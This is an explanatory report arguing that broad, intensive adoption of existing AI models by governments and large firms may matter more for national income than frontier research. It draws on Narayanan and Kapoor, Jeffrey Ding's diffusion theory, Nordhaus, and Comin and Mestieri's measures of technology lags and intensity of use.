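# The spread of AI through governments and large firms, and whether it matters more than frontier research

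## What does it mean for AI to spread through an economy?

The diffusion of artificial intelligence is its spread through a whole economy, including both how many people and organisations use AI and how much they use it. Economists study diffusion separately from invention, as they did for electricity and the computer, because a country can invent a technology and then benefit from it less than its neighbours do. In AI policy, many economists and political scientists argue that a country gains more from quickly putting existing models to work in public services and industry than from building the best models. They are concerned with the real economy, meaning the production of goods and services, including public ones, rather than financial markets or the AI industry itself.

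The AI discussed here is mostly general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. A model is the trained core of such a system, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time, and frontier research tries to build models more capable than any that exist.

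### Four steps, from a model to an economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their guide to *AI as Normal Technology* that a long causal chain connects a gain in AI capability to any effect on society. They divide the chain into four stages, borrowing from the older theory of how innovations spread. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, explains their argument with an example from legal work that can illustrate all four stages.

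The spread of AI starts with invention, when an AI company trains a new version of a large language model, a model that reads and writes text. Developers judge it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and it may well pass the bar exam. A software firm then turns the model into a legal research tool it can sell. The firm connects the model to a database of judgments, adds links to the cases, and checks that the cases exist, because language models sometimes make them up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 talk for a World Bank conference, Narayanan emphasizes the gap between model and product, since lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A fairer test of the product is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a job with and without the tool.

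Adoption comes next, when one law firm buys the tool and its lawyers start using it. Surveys can measure this. Diffusion happens when many law firms, courts and company legal departments buy the tool and rearrange their work around it. Partners hire fewer juniors to read documents, clients refuse to pay by the hour for research that takes a minute, and judges write rules for filings that AI drafted. An economist wouldn't expect to see much change in the statistics on output or prices until this point.

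Adoption also helps invention to some extent. Narayanan argues that developers have largely used up what a model can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which is possible only where people use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. A country that adopts AI widely may therefore help its own model developers, so the choice between adoption and invention is less clear-cut than it sounds.

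Some of the disagreement over how fast AI is spreading comes from people measuring different things. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) that the speed of adoption has no precedent, since the internet needed about five years to reach rates that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such claims that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight and few of them may use it. When they wrote, OpenAI's ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year, and fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Both observations can be true, since Anthropic was counting people who use AI at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how long people use it and what for.

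### The economists' vocabulary

Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country or organisation the adoption lag, and how much an adopter then uses it the intensity of use. The lag can be long for a railway or a telephone network because somebody has to lay track or cable first. For a chatbot it can be a day, and most of the delay is then in the intensity of use. In his 2025 talk, Narayanan compared the roughly 40% of US adults who used generative AI with its share of work hours, somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5%. Economists told Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, that AI use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

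A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and has uses in nearly every sector. (General-purpose AI is a narrower idea, which describes what a single model can do rather than what happens across the economy.) Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, recounts how economists learned from business computing in the 1990s that a broadly useful technology creates value only where users adapt it to their own circumstances. This takes real inventive effort because it depends on knowledge of the user's own processes and data that no supplier has. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein called this effort co-invention. A law firm is co-inventing, for example, when it works out how to summarise one area of regulatory practice from its own archive, using a model anyone can buy.

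Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. If an office that settles 4,000 claims a month later settles 4,400 with the same staff, building and computers, its total factor productivity has risen by 10%. If it settles 4,400 because it hired more people, productivity may not have risen at all. Economists care about the measure because it is the part of growth that a country gets without working longer or investing more. But *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) points out that higher total factor productivity is an expected result of a technology's spread, not a measure of it. An economy could be using AI widely and have gained little productivity so far.

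### Access to a model in December 2026

A few US companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead frontier research. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, are behind them. The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that it is about three months behind the best model that the public can use. Developers of open-weight models may still keep their training data and methods private, and some licences restrict commercial use (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

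An organisation that wants a strong model can therefore rent or download one within days of its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) offered it through its own cloud service the same day. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. At those prices, reading a 10,000-token case file and writing a 1,000-token summary costs about twelve cents.

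Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but without the safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that apply and qualify can use it. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives have forced Anthropic to pull earlier models in these families. A foreign ministry planning to run its services on a rented American model might reasonably worry that the same could happen to the model it uses.

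But plenty of office work does not need the leading model. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight models do almost as well as frontier models on his company's benchmark of enterprise tasks. DevRev is a vendor and built the test itself, so his claim should be discounted somewhat. Still, developers seem to be acting on the same belief. On a gateway run by the software company Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to models, the open-weight share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% the following August.

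*The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that when nearly every organisation can get the same model, differences in what they gain from it must come from absorptive capacity, a term from management research for how well an organisation can recognise outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. "Must" seems too strong, since a call centre has more for a language model to do than a quarry has. But among organisations in the same line of work, absorptive capacity is a good first guess.

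### A benefits office in three stages

Imagine an ordinary public office that decides claims for a welfare benefit. Its 120 caseworkers decide 4,000 claims a month, spending about four hours on each. But each claimant waits six weeks for a decision, because the file spends most of that time in a queue or held up by a payslip that nobody noticed was missing until week three.

In the first year the office buys its staff a chatbot. Caseworkers use it to draft letters and look up guidance, which saves each of them perhaps ten minutes of the four hours they spend on a claim, or about 4%. Nothing else changes, and claimants notice no difference because their claims are still on hold until the payslip arrives.

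In the second year the office links a model to its case files. Engineers have to get data out of an old database, and security officers have to approve the connection. If the law forbids the records from leaving the building, the office has to run an open-weight model on its own machines. Once it works, the tool reads the whole file, lists the missing documents and drafts a decision for the caseworker to check. The work on a claim falls from four hours to three, so the same staff could decide a third more claims. The queues get shorter and the average wait falls to maybe five weeks, but the payslip still arrives late because the tool opens the file no earlier than the caseworker used to.

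Then the office redesigns the process. A claimant fills in the form online, and the tool checks the documents and flags any missing payslip before the claimant leaves the page. Straightforward claims reach an official for approval the same day, and most caseworkers move to difficult cases and appeals. To get this far, the office has to retrain staff, agree with the ministry's lawyers on who is responsible for a decision, and find a way to catch mistakes that the tool might repeat a thousand times before anyone complains. The wait falls to days, though the model may be the same one staff were chatting with in the first year.

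The office had access to AI from the start, but it began using AI in production, inside the process that produces decisions, only in the second year, and it got most of the benefit in the last stage. A statistician who asked every year whether the office uses AI would hear "yes" every time. Castellacci criticizes firm surveys in general for counting a firm as a user whether it has bought an assistant for drafting emails or rebuilt its core process. He suggests this as one of several possible reasons why researchers find widespread use but small effects.

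Castellacci describes a real example of the middle stage. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, and applied it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. The case comes from a World Economic Forum collection that selects for demonstrated success, so it shows what is possible but is weak evidence of what is typical. *The Deployment Wall* cites Everett Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread is the standard one, for the point that most failures happen after organisations decide to adopt an innovation, while they are trying to make it work.

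### The claim

The claim that adoption matters more than frontier research means, more exactly, that a country adds more to its national income by getting its government and large firms to use existing AI models heavily and soon than by developing its own frontier models. This combines three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others.

One claim is that adoption yields more national income than invention. This claim applies to a single country, because somebody must invent the models that everyone else adopts. It also concerns the next unit of money or talent, such as whether a government should spend its next billion dollars on training models or on using them in ministries like the one that runs the benefits office. A model's builders earn what they can charge for it, while its users gain from producing things more cheaply or better, minus what they pay for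 it, some of which goes abroad. Narayanan summarizes the policy advice as "Promote diffusion, not innovation".

Whether that is right depends largely on whether better models will remove the obstacles to using them. Narayanan and Kapoor think they won't, because most of the obstacles lie in laws, habits and organisations rather than in the technology. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves. If a future model could do most of the benefits office's redesign, including the database, building that model would itself speed adoption, at least for whoever gets to use it.

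The claim is also that governments and large firms are the adopters that matter most. The most obvious reason is their size. Governments in rich countries typically spend around two-fifths of national income, although much of that goes to households as pensions and other payments, and on average they employ nearly a fifth of workers. In the United States, firms with 500 or more employees provide a little over half of private-sector jobs. When organisations this large change how they work, a large share of the economy changes too. Large firms are also ahead in adopting AI. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found them more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm.

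Governments and large firms also matter because they influence everyone else. A health service or a carmaker that buys AI in bulk can insist on security standards and data formats that suppliers then build into what they sell to others. Large firms can also lead their suppliers to adopt AI. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* cites evidence that countries more involved in global value chains, the cross-border sequences of firms that make a product, adopt and use new technologies at a higher rate. Governments also write rules that bind others. A ministry decides whether patient records may go to a rented model and whether an official must sign each benefit decision, and hospitals and councils must follow those choices without having a say in them.

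None of this guarantees that big organisations will use AI well. Castellacci expects that a small professional firm with a good archive may be better than a large bureaucracy at finding new uses for generative AI, because this takes knowledge of the work and a willingness to reorganise it. He does think size helps with building systems in-house, which requires paying for specialists and infrastructure year after year. He calls his account of how firms develop conjecture, so the case for singling out large organisations rests mainly on their size and influence.

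The speed of adoption may matter, as well as the level of use that a country eventually reaches. Suppose full use of AI would raise national income by 5%, and one country gets there in five years and another in fifteen, each at a steady pace. Both end up with the same gain, but the slower country forgoes income worth a quarter of one year's output along the way (5% times half of the ten-year difference, ignoring growth and interest).

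Waiting also has benefits. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and it is cheaper and up to 30% faster, so an organisation that waits gets more for its money. It can also learn from other people's mistakes. Castellacci argues that two economies with identical adoption rates could get quite different results, depending on whether their organisations use AI for standard tasks or for something new. A government that hurries every office into buying chatbots gets the 4% sooner, but it gets the reduction from six weeks to days sooner only if the faster purchase also speeds up the redesign.

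## Why might using AI widely matter more than inventing it?

Much of the case that using AI widely matters more than inventing it comes from economic history. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has done the most to make that case. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he asks how technological revolutions let one great power overtake another.

Scholars of international relations have usually argued that a country becomes a great power by dominating a leading sector, meaning a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals a century later. The country invents the key products, keeps rivals from copying them for as long as it can, and earns near-monopoly profits in the meantime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this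 view, that great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

Ding thinks this misdescribes the technologies that matter most. A general-purpose technology has potential users in nearly every sector, so one country can hardly monopolize all the inventions that complement it, and it raises national productivity only after farms, factories and offices adopt it. He argues that a country pulls ahead by spreading the technology through more of its economy than its rivals do, regardless of who invented it.

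A modest productivity gain across much of the economy can raise output more than a large gain in one small industry. Suppose, for illustration, that a new industry makes up 3% of an economy and doubles its productivity, which raises national output by roughly 3%. If a general-purpose technology instead raises productivity by only 10%, but in sectors that make up 60% of the economy, output rises by roughly 6%.

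The two views also differ on when the gains come. A country that relies on a leading sector earns the most early on, before others copy it, whereas a general-purpose technology pays off late, after decades of training people and adapting workplaces. For this reason, Ding called the contest over AI a "diffusion marathon" in an interview with the bank UBS.

Ding also supports his historical argument with economic research. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, he cites Jakob Madsen's estimate that 93% of the growth in total factor productivity in OECD countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that research spending and patenting rates tracked later productivity less well than measures of how widely people shared information about new products and processes.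 Madsen's figure would presumably be much lower for the United States, which produces much of the knowledge that other countries import. For a mid-ranking rich country, it suggests that most productivity growth already depends on using other people's ideas.

### Three industrial revolutions

Britain became the leading economy in the early nineteenth century, during the First Industrial Revolution. *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews with a reply from Ding, retells his explanation. British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, while mechanics' institutes held lectures at night. With so many people able to build and mend machines, mechanisation spread well beyond the cotton mills. But Britain had also invented much of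 the machinery, so this case does little to show whether invention or spread mattered more.

The United States overtook Britain in the Second Industrial Revolution, a case where the two theories point to different countries. If leading sectors decided the matter, Germany should have won, because it had the star chemists and the breakthroughs in the chemical industry. The United States had machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let factories assemble guns, sewing machines or bicycles from standard pieces without fitting each one by hand. American firms also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. Ding credits American schools and technical associations with producing enough ordinary engineers to make these methods routine. Germany rose too, but it did not lead in productivity across the whole economy.

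The Third Industrial Revolution was in computing. In the 1980s, Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many prominent commentators expected it to displace the United States as the leading economy. Instead, Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that total factor productivity grew about as fast in Japan as in America in the sectors that produced information technology, but Japan fell far behind in the sectors that used it intensively. Meanwhile, American universities had made computer science a standard degree, and American firms could hire software engineers from all over the world.

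Ding calls the education and training systems that widen the pool of people with the relevant engineering skills "skill infrastructure". These systems fill shortages of talent and carry information between the people who make a technology and the people who apply it. He cares much more about how many people are good enough than about how brilliant the best are. For AI, he told UBS, good enough means a developer who can take an open-source model, fine-tune it (train it further) on an industry's own data, and build a working trial of how a company might use it. The benefits office in the earlier example needed someone like this to connect a model to its case files, and a country with the world's best AI laboratory could still have nobody to do that work.

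### Who keeps the value of an invention

Economists have another argument for adoption that doesn't involve great powers. Inventors keep very little of the value they create. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in the United States after the Second World War captured 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation, meaning its value to society above the cost of producing it.

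*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates the profits that firms earn by keeping some of the returns from an innovation, both for the American economy outside farming and for major industries. Firms keep only a small share of the gains, because they capture around 7% at the start and competition then erodes that profit by around 20% a year. Customers get the rest, mostly as lower prices and better products.

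Suppose a technology such as AI is worth $1,000 billion to the world after the cost of inventing it, and its inventors keep $22 billion. If the remaining $978 billion goes to countries in proportion to their output, an economy with 4% of world output gets about $39 billion by using what others invented. The United States, with roughly a quarter of world output, gets about $245 billion as a user, far more than the inventors would earn even if they were all American.

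By the same calculation, the case for use is weaker for small countries. A country with 1% of world output gets about $10 billion of the $978 billion from using AI, so owning the winning company would be worth more to it. But a laboratory that comes fifth may earn nothing, while a country can gain from using AI without beating anyone. Those gains depend on changing how the country works, and one whose offices use AI only to draft letters will get less than its share.

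Nordhaus's figure is an average over all kinds of innovation, and his data end long before the AI industry began. The few companies that can afford enormous data centres might keep a larger share. But even if they kept ten times the share he found, users would still get nearly four-fifths of the benefit. Profit also understates what a country gains by hosting inventors, since it leaves out well-paid jobs and the know-how that spreads to neighbouring firms.

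NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* raises the possibility that the technology bubble of the late 1990s grew partly because investors overestimated how much of the gain from their innovations firms could keep. Ding suspects that much of today's spending on giant data centres will not pay off soon for the companies doing it, but he expects the wider economy to gain in the long run.

### China's "diffusion deficit"

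Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when it is good at inventing but much worse at spreading inventions. His main historical example is the Soviet Union, which outsiders overrated after the war because they looked at its scientific achievements and paid too little attention to whether its factories adopted them.

He argues that observers are now making the same mistake about China. To measure the deficit, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the UN's intellectual property agency, into two groups. He counted the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms as innovation capacity, and the strength of links between businesses and universities, among other things, as diffusion capacity. He averaged each country's world rank within each group. China ranked close to the United States on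 innovation and about twenty places behind it on diffusion. The table gives these averages along with other figures from Ding's testimony.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, innovation indicators (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank, diffusion indicators (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of digital technology (2017) | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing (2018) | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
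| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–21) | 29 | 159 |

Ding acknowledges that China spread some technologies extremely fast, including mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he thinks these are exceptions. Chinese businesses were slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and the main kinds of industrial software. He stood by this conclusion a year later in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024).

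The index deserves some caution. Ding chose which indicators went into which group, and an average of ranks doesn't show how far apart the countries are. Links between universities and firms may help a technology spread, but they don't measure whether it has. All of the data also predate ChatGPT.

One of Ding's predictions from that period has already failed. In the same testimony, he repeated a claim he had made with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months". Raschka estimates that the gap is now about three months. The error counts against Ding's forecasting of invention but not against his theory, which gives invention a smaller role. If anything, the narrower gap makes China a cleaner test of the theory. Ding would now expect a country near the frontier with weak diffusion to fail to overtake the United States economically,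 as Japan did.

The political scientist David Kang, one of the roundtable's reviewers, cites a more awkward figure from Ding's own book. Rising total factor productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Kang takes this as a sign that China may have more room to innovate and catch up than people assume. It also suggests that China was rather good at putting foreign technology to work. Ding might answer that catching up from a very low level is easier, and his testimony mentions the "advantages of backwardness". In his reply to Kang, he says that China's economy is still only about 65% the size of America's and that the productivity gap is wider.

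### Objections to the history

Spread is hard to separate from invention, and Ding calls them "entangled, overlapping processes". The country that invents a technology gets a head start in using it. Users also need some knowledge that is never written down and is easier to pick up near the inventors. Perhaps the countries that spread technologies well did so because they were already ahead.

Japan is important to the argument because it may separate the effect of leading key sectors from the effect of spreading technology widely. The political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think it does, because Japan dominated key sectors without spreading computing widely, and the expected change of leadership never came. Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to catch the United States and then failed to carry out the economic reforms it needed. Ding replies that Japan's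 challenge was real. In the early 1990s its income per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%.

That reply addresses population better than reform. Ding could add that a nationwide slump should have hurt the makers of computers as well as the users, and the makers kept pace. But Japan's electronics firms had to compete worldwide, while its shops and banks mostly did not, so a failure to open up domestic services might produce the same pattern even if skills and training played no part.

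Three revolutions are also a small sample for a general rule, though no reviewer presses the point. Wei and Solingen praise a chapter in which Ding uses statistics from a larger set of countries to study software engineering skills and computerisation. Those statistics are relevant to whether skills help a technology spread. It is harder to test whether that spread then changes which country leads the world economy, because such changes have been so rare.

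Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because a government in 2026 can't follow the advice to spread general-purpose technologies unless it knows which ones they are. Wei and Solingen similarly argue that the book should specify in advance which skill-building institutions will work, since otherwise one simply infers from a successful outcome that the institutions were good. Ding admits that he gives no blueprint, because the institutions changed from night lectures to computer science degrees while their function stayed the same. To identify general-purpose technologies, he cites Sergio Petralia, who counts how many different classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. He also uses a rougher test, by which AI is more general than electric cars because it is changing how people make and run them, while they are not changing AI. These tests seem safe enough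 to rely on for AI, but less helpful for whatever comes after it.

Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", with no trade-offs and no losers. If a technology takes decades to pay off, he says, even far-sighted politicians have little reason to act. Ding concedes part of this, explaining that a policy that helps one industry creates a small group of winners who will fight for it, while the gains from diffusion are spread across the whole economy. He thinks decentralised systems may handle this problem better, but he leaves the question to others. He is less sympathetic to the demand that he make his findings easy to use, saying that his job was to answer the question and politicians can do theirs. He does advise them against some policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the American supply of AI engineers.

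The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, and by what measure. AI uptake is hard to measure. Ding himself told UBS that when 90% of businesses in a sector report using AI, the number "probably misleads more than it informs". He prefers to look at job advertisements for AI engineers and each sector's token use, though he admits that some tokens are wasted.

### Limits Ding sets on the theory

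Ding claims less than some people who quote him. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that his book does not explain why Britain became a great power. It examines how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. His answer concerns productivity and long-run economic growth. In his Senate testimony, he said that this answer has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military power, where a focus on who invents first may be right.

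Even in war, though, being first may not be enough. Ding and Allan Dafoe have studied how electricity changed armed forces, and they argue that such effects come slowly and favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. But a government worried about a rival's new cyberweapon can't wait that long. Whether access to the newest models matters more in such cases is a question for later in this report.

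Ding's theory is also about which countries lead. A country of ten million people will not become a great power however well it uses AI, and its government cares mainly about income. Ding's mechanism still applies there, since broad use raises productivity whatever a country's rank, but his evidence comes mostly from large countries.

### The United States and China now

Ding has not changed his view as Chinese models have improved. Early in 2026 he told the South China Morning Post, in an interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), that the contest would depend on how each country gradually embeds AI in its economy over decades. He told UBS that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail". He said DeepSeek and others show that China has exceptional firms, but many Chinese businesses lack cloud computing and have not even digitised their records. They are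 also less willing to pay for AI subscriptions, which gives Chinese laboratories less reason to invest.

He criticises both the Chinese and American governments. He argues that the more China returns to development led by the Communist Party, the worse it will do at spreading AI, because small and medium-sized businesses adopt general-purpose technologies for market reasons, not on instruction. He thinks American controls on exports of advanced chips reflect the old wish to monopolise inventions. But chips also run models for ordinary users, so the controls may slow China's use of AI as well as its research. In American policy, he worries most about the restrictions on foreign students and the cuts to the universities and community colleges that train ordinary engineers.

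Others see the contest almost the opposite way. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that "China is running a different kind of race", aimed at diffusion, while the United States chases breakthroughs. Chan and Ding could both be right, since Chan is describing China's goals and Ding is assessing its abilities. Surveys don't settle the question, since CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that comparisons of adoption in the two countries contradict each other, depending on the survey and its criteria.

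Ding has recently added accidents to the factors that could decide the outcome. Safety fears slowed the spread of nuclear power, and he thinks more prudent regulation in some countries might have eventually led to wider use. A single prominent AI failure could set adoption back by years. If so, a government that rushes AI into its services may end up using less of it than one that took more care at the start.

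## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and what did the delay cost?

Ding's evidence comes mostly from three industrial revolutions and a handful of great powers. Economists have measured, across many technologies and countries, how late each technology arrived and how heavily people then used it.

A simple way to measure a country's delay in using a technology is to count the years since the United States last had the same level of use. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so it was 41 years behind. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) call this the usage lag. The lag alone doesn't show whether Uruguay got electricity late or got it early but used little of it.

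### Separating late arrival from light use

Since the 1950s, economists have usually drawn the spread of a technology as an S-shaped curve, in which a few users adopt it early, then most do, and the rest follow late. A company counts as an adopter on that curve whether one worker uses the technology or all do. Comin and two colleagues instead measured the amount of use, such as card payments per person rather than the share of people who own a card. By that measure, the S-shape fitted badly in 53% of the cases they could test.

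In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated how long countries took to adopt new technologies by comparing their usage curves. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, telephone use climbs steeply at first and then more slowly. The curve has roughly the same shape in every country but sits further to the right in some, and Comin and Hobijn treat that sideways distance as the adoption lag. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they found an average lag of 45 years after invention, and they estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

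The lines also sit at different heights. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) interprets the vertical distance between them as a difference in intensity of use.

Comin and Mestieri infer when a technology arrived in each country from the shape of its adoption curve, so they don't need a record of the first telephone. Suppose two countries have the same number of telephones relative to income, but growth is slowing sharply in one and is steady in the other. The first country must have started more recently, because it is still on the part of the curve that bends. The bend gives the starting date, and any gap that remains after allowing for different starting dates is a gap in intensity. Rich countries also buy more of nearly everything, so Comin and Mestieri remove the effect of income by assuming that a country with 1% more output uses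 1% more of each technology.

They estimate the shape of each curve from the countries with the longest records, usually the United States, Britain and France, and then fit that shape to the other countries. This works only where the data cover the bend in the curve. Of 1,841 country-technology pairs, they kept the 65% that gave plausible and precise lags.

### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri's sample covers 25 major technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 42 years after its invention, and the average lag ranged from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet.

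They estimate that the intensity of use in non-Western countries is 47% of the level in 17 "Western" ones, a group that includes Japan. Intensity here measures productivity rather than the number of machines, so a typical technology is about half as productive in non-Western countries because of how they use it, apart from any effect of when it arrived. The true gap may be larger, since the average behind the 47% seems to include the Western countries themselves. The trend they estimate for non-Western countries alone implies a figure a little under 40%.

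One of the two gaps narrowed and the other widened. The table uses Comin and Mestieri's trend lines to compare a technology invented in 1820 with one invented in 1983.

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 24% |

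These are trend lines fitted to scattered data, and the one for intensity explains only about a tenth of the variation. But Comin and Mestieri still found the divergence after every change they made to their method.

They then put both trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of the growth in the income gap this would reproduce. Between 1820 and 2000, income per person in Western countries rose from roughly twice the level elsewhere to seven times, so the gap widened by a factor of 3.9. In the model, the gap widens by a factor of 2.9, about three-quarters as much. Different assumptions about where growth comes from give factors between 2.5 and 3.3.

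Late arrival of technology accounts for about half of the simulated divergence in income between Western and other countries in the nineteenth century. The simulated industrial revolution begins in 1765, but growth does not speed up until around 1830 in the West and around 1870 elsewhere. In the twentieth century, shorter lags narrowed the income gap, while differences in how much countries used the technologies widened it. When the gap in use is held at its pre-industrial level, the model gives almost the same income ratio in 2000 as in 1820.

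### What a delay costs

Comin and Mestieri's 2014 chapter gives an equation for a country's productivity in a single technology, once it has arrived:

$$Z = k \, a \, e^{\chi\tau + \gamma(t-D)} \left(1 - e^{-\frac{\gamma}{\mu-1}(t-D-\tau)}\right)^{\mu-1}$$

- $Z$ is the technology's total factor productivity.
- $k$ is a constant, the same in every country.
- $a$ is the intensity of use. If it halves, so does productivity.
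- $e^{\chi\tau + \gamma(t-D)}$ is the quality of the newest version in use. Here $t$ is the current year, $\tau$ the year of invention and $D$ the adoption lag, so $t-D$ is the year when that version first appeared anywhere. Each year's version is better than the last by the rate $\gamma$, and $\chi$ allows for later inventions being better from the start.
- The bracket is the gain from having many versions in use side by side. It is small when a technology has just arrived and levels off as versions accumulate. A higher $\mu$ means that one version is a poorer substitute for another.

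If two countries differ only in their adoption lag, and we ignore the bracket for now, their relative productivity is $e^{-\gamma \times \text{gap}}$. If each year's version is 1% better than the last and one country is 20 years behind, its productivity in that technology is $e^{-0.01 \times 20} \approx 0.82$ times the leader's, or about 18% lower.

The term in brackets makes the shortfall larger while a technology is young, because the follower also has fewer versions to choose from. With Comin and Mestieri's value of 1.3 for $\mu$, the shortfall rises from 18% to about 24% if the technology is 50 years old and the leader adopted it immediately.

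The 18% shortfall is in one technology, not in national income. If a tenth of the economy depends on that technology, the country loses a little under 2% of its output each year until it catches up.

The same lag causes a larger productivity shortfall when the technology improves faster. The next table gives the shortfall for different lags and rates of improvement, again leaving out the bracket.

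| Improvement per year | 2 years behind | 5 years behind | 20 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 39% | 86% |

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily cost less, because the cost depends on the length of the lag multiplied by the technology's rate of improvement. Being two years behind in a technology that improves by 10% a year costs about as much as being twenty years behind in one that improves by 1% a year.

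The rate $\gamma$ is the improvement in what users produce, so the rise in AI benchmark scores is the wrong number to put into this formula. A model that scores far higher may do little for a benefits office that is still waiting for a payslip. Nobody has a good estimate of $\gamma$ for AI, and it probably differs a lot between, say, programming and elderly care. A later section models a country that follows a moving frontier to examine when this cost becomes decisive.

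A country can lose more by using a technology lightly than by adopting it decades late. If the technology improves 1% a year, a country that uses it at 47% of the leader's intensity loses as much as one that is about 75 years behind.

### Why lags shortened while use diverged

The reasons for shorter lags are fairly uncontroversial. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter in a report by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points to faster news of inventions and to existing infrastructure, such as the internet for chatbots. Electric cars are recent but still have a long lag because they need charging stations and a stronger grid.

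Some of the shortening may come from how researchers date inventions. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), repeated Comin and Mestieri's exercise with 31 technologies and got similar averages, a lag of 41 years and use at 53% of the level in advanced economies. They date the electric car to a General Motors prototype in 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years. But they date 3G mobile networks to their public launch in Japan in 2001, after engineers had finished the prototypes, which gives a lag of 7 years. The difference would be smaller if they had dated both the same way.

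The divergence in use is harder to explain. Comin and Mestieri found no trend toward newer technologies needing more capital. Geography can't be the cause, since it has hardly changed, and political institutions have become more alike across countries in the same period. Comin suggests in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* that the most natural candidate is knowledge, which people gain largely by using earlier technologies. A firm that has run one kind of machine for years can see what to do with the next, and has workers who can train others. Each new technology then adds to the advantage of whoever used the last one well. He supports this with examples of countries that led a sector around 1500, set up schools to teach its skills, and later adopted newer technologies in that sector more quickly.

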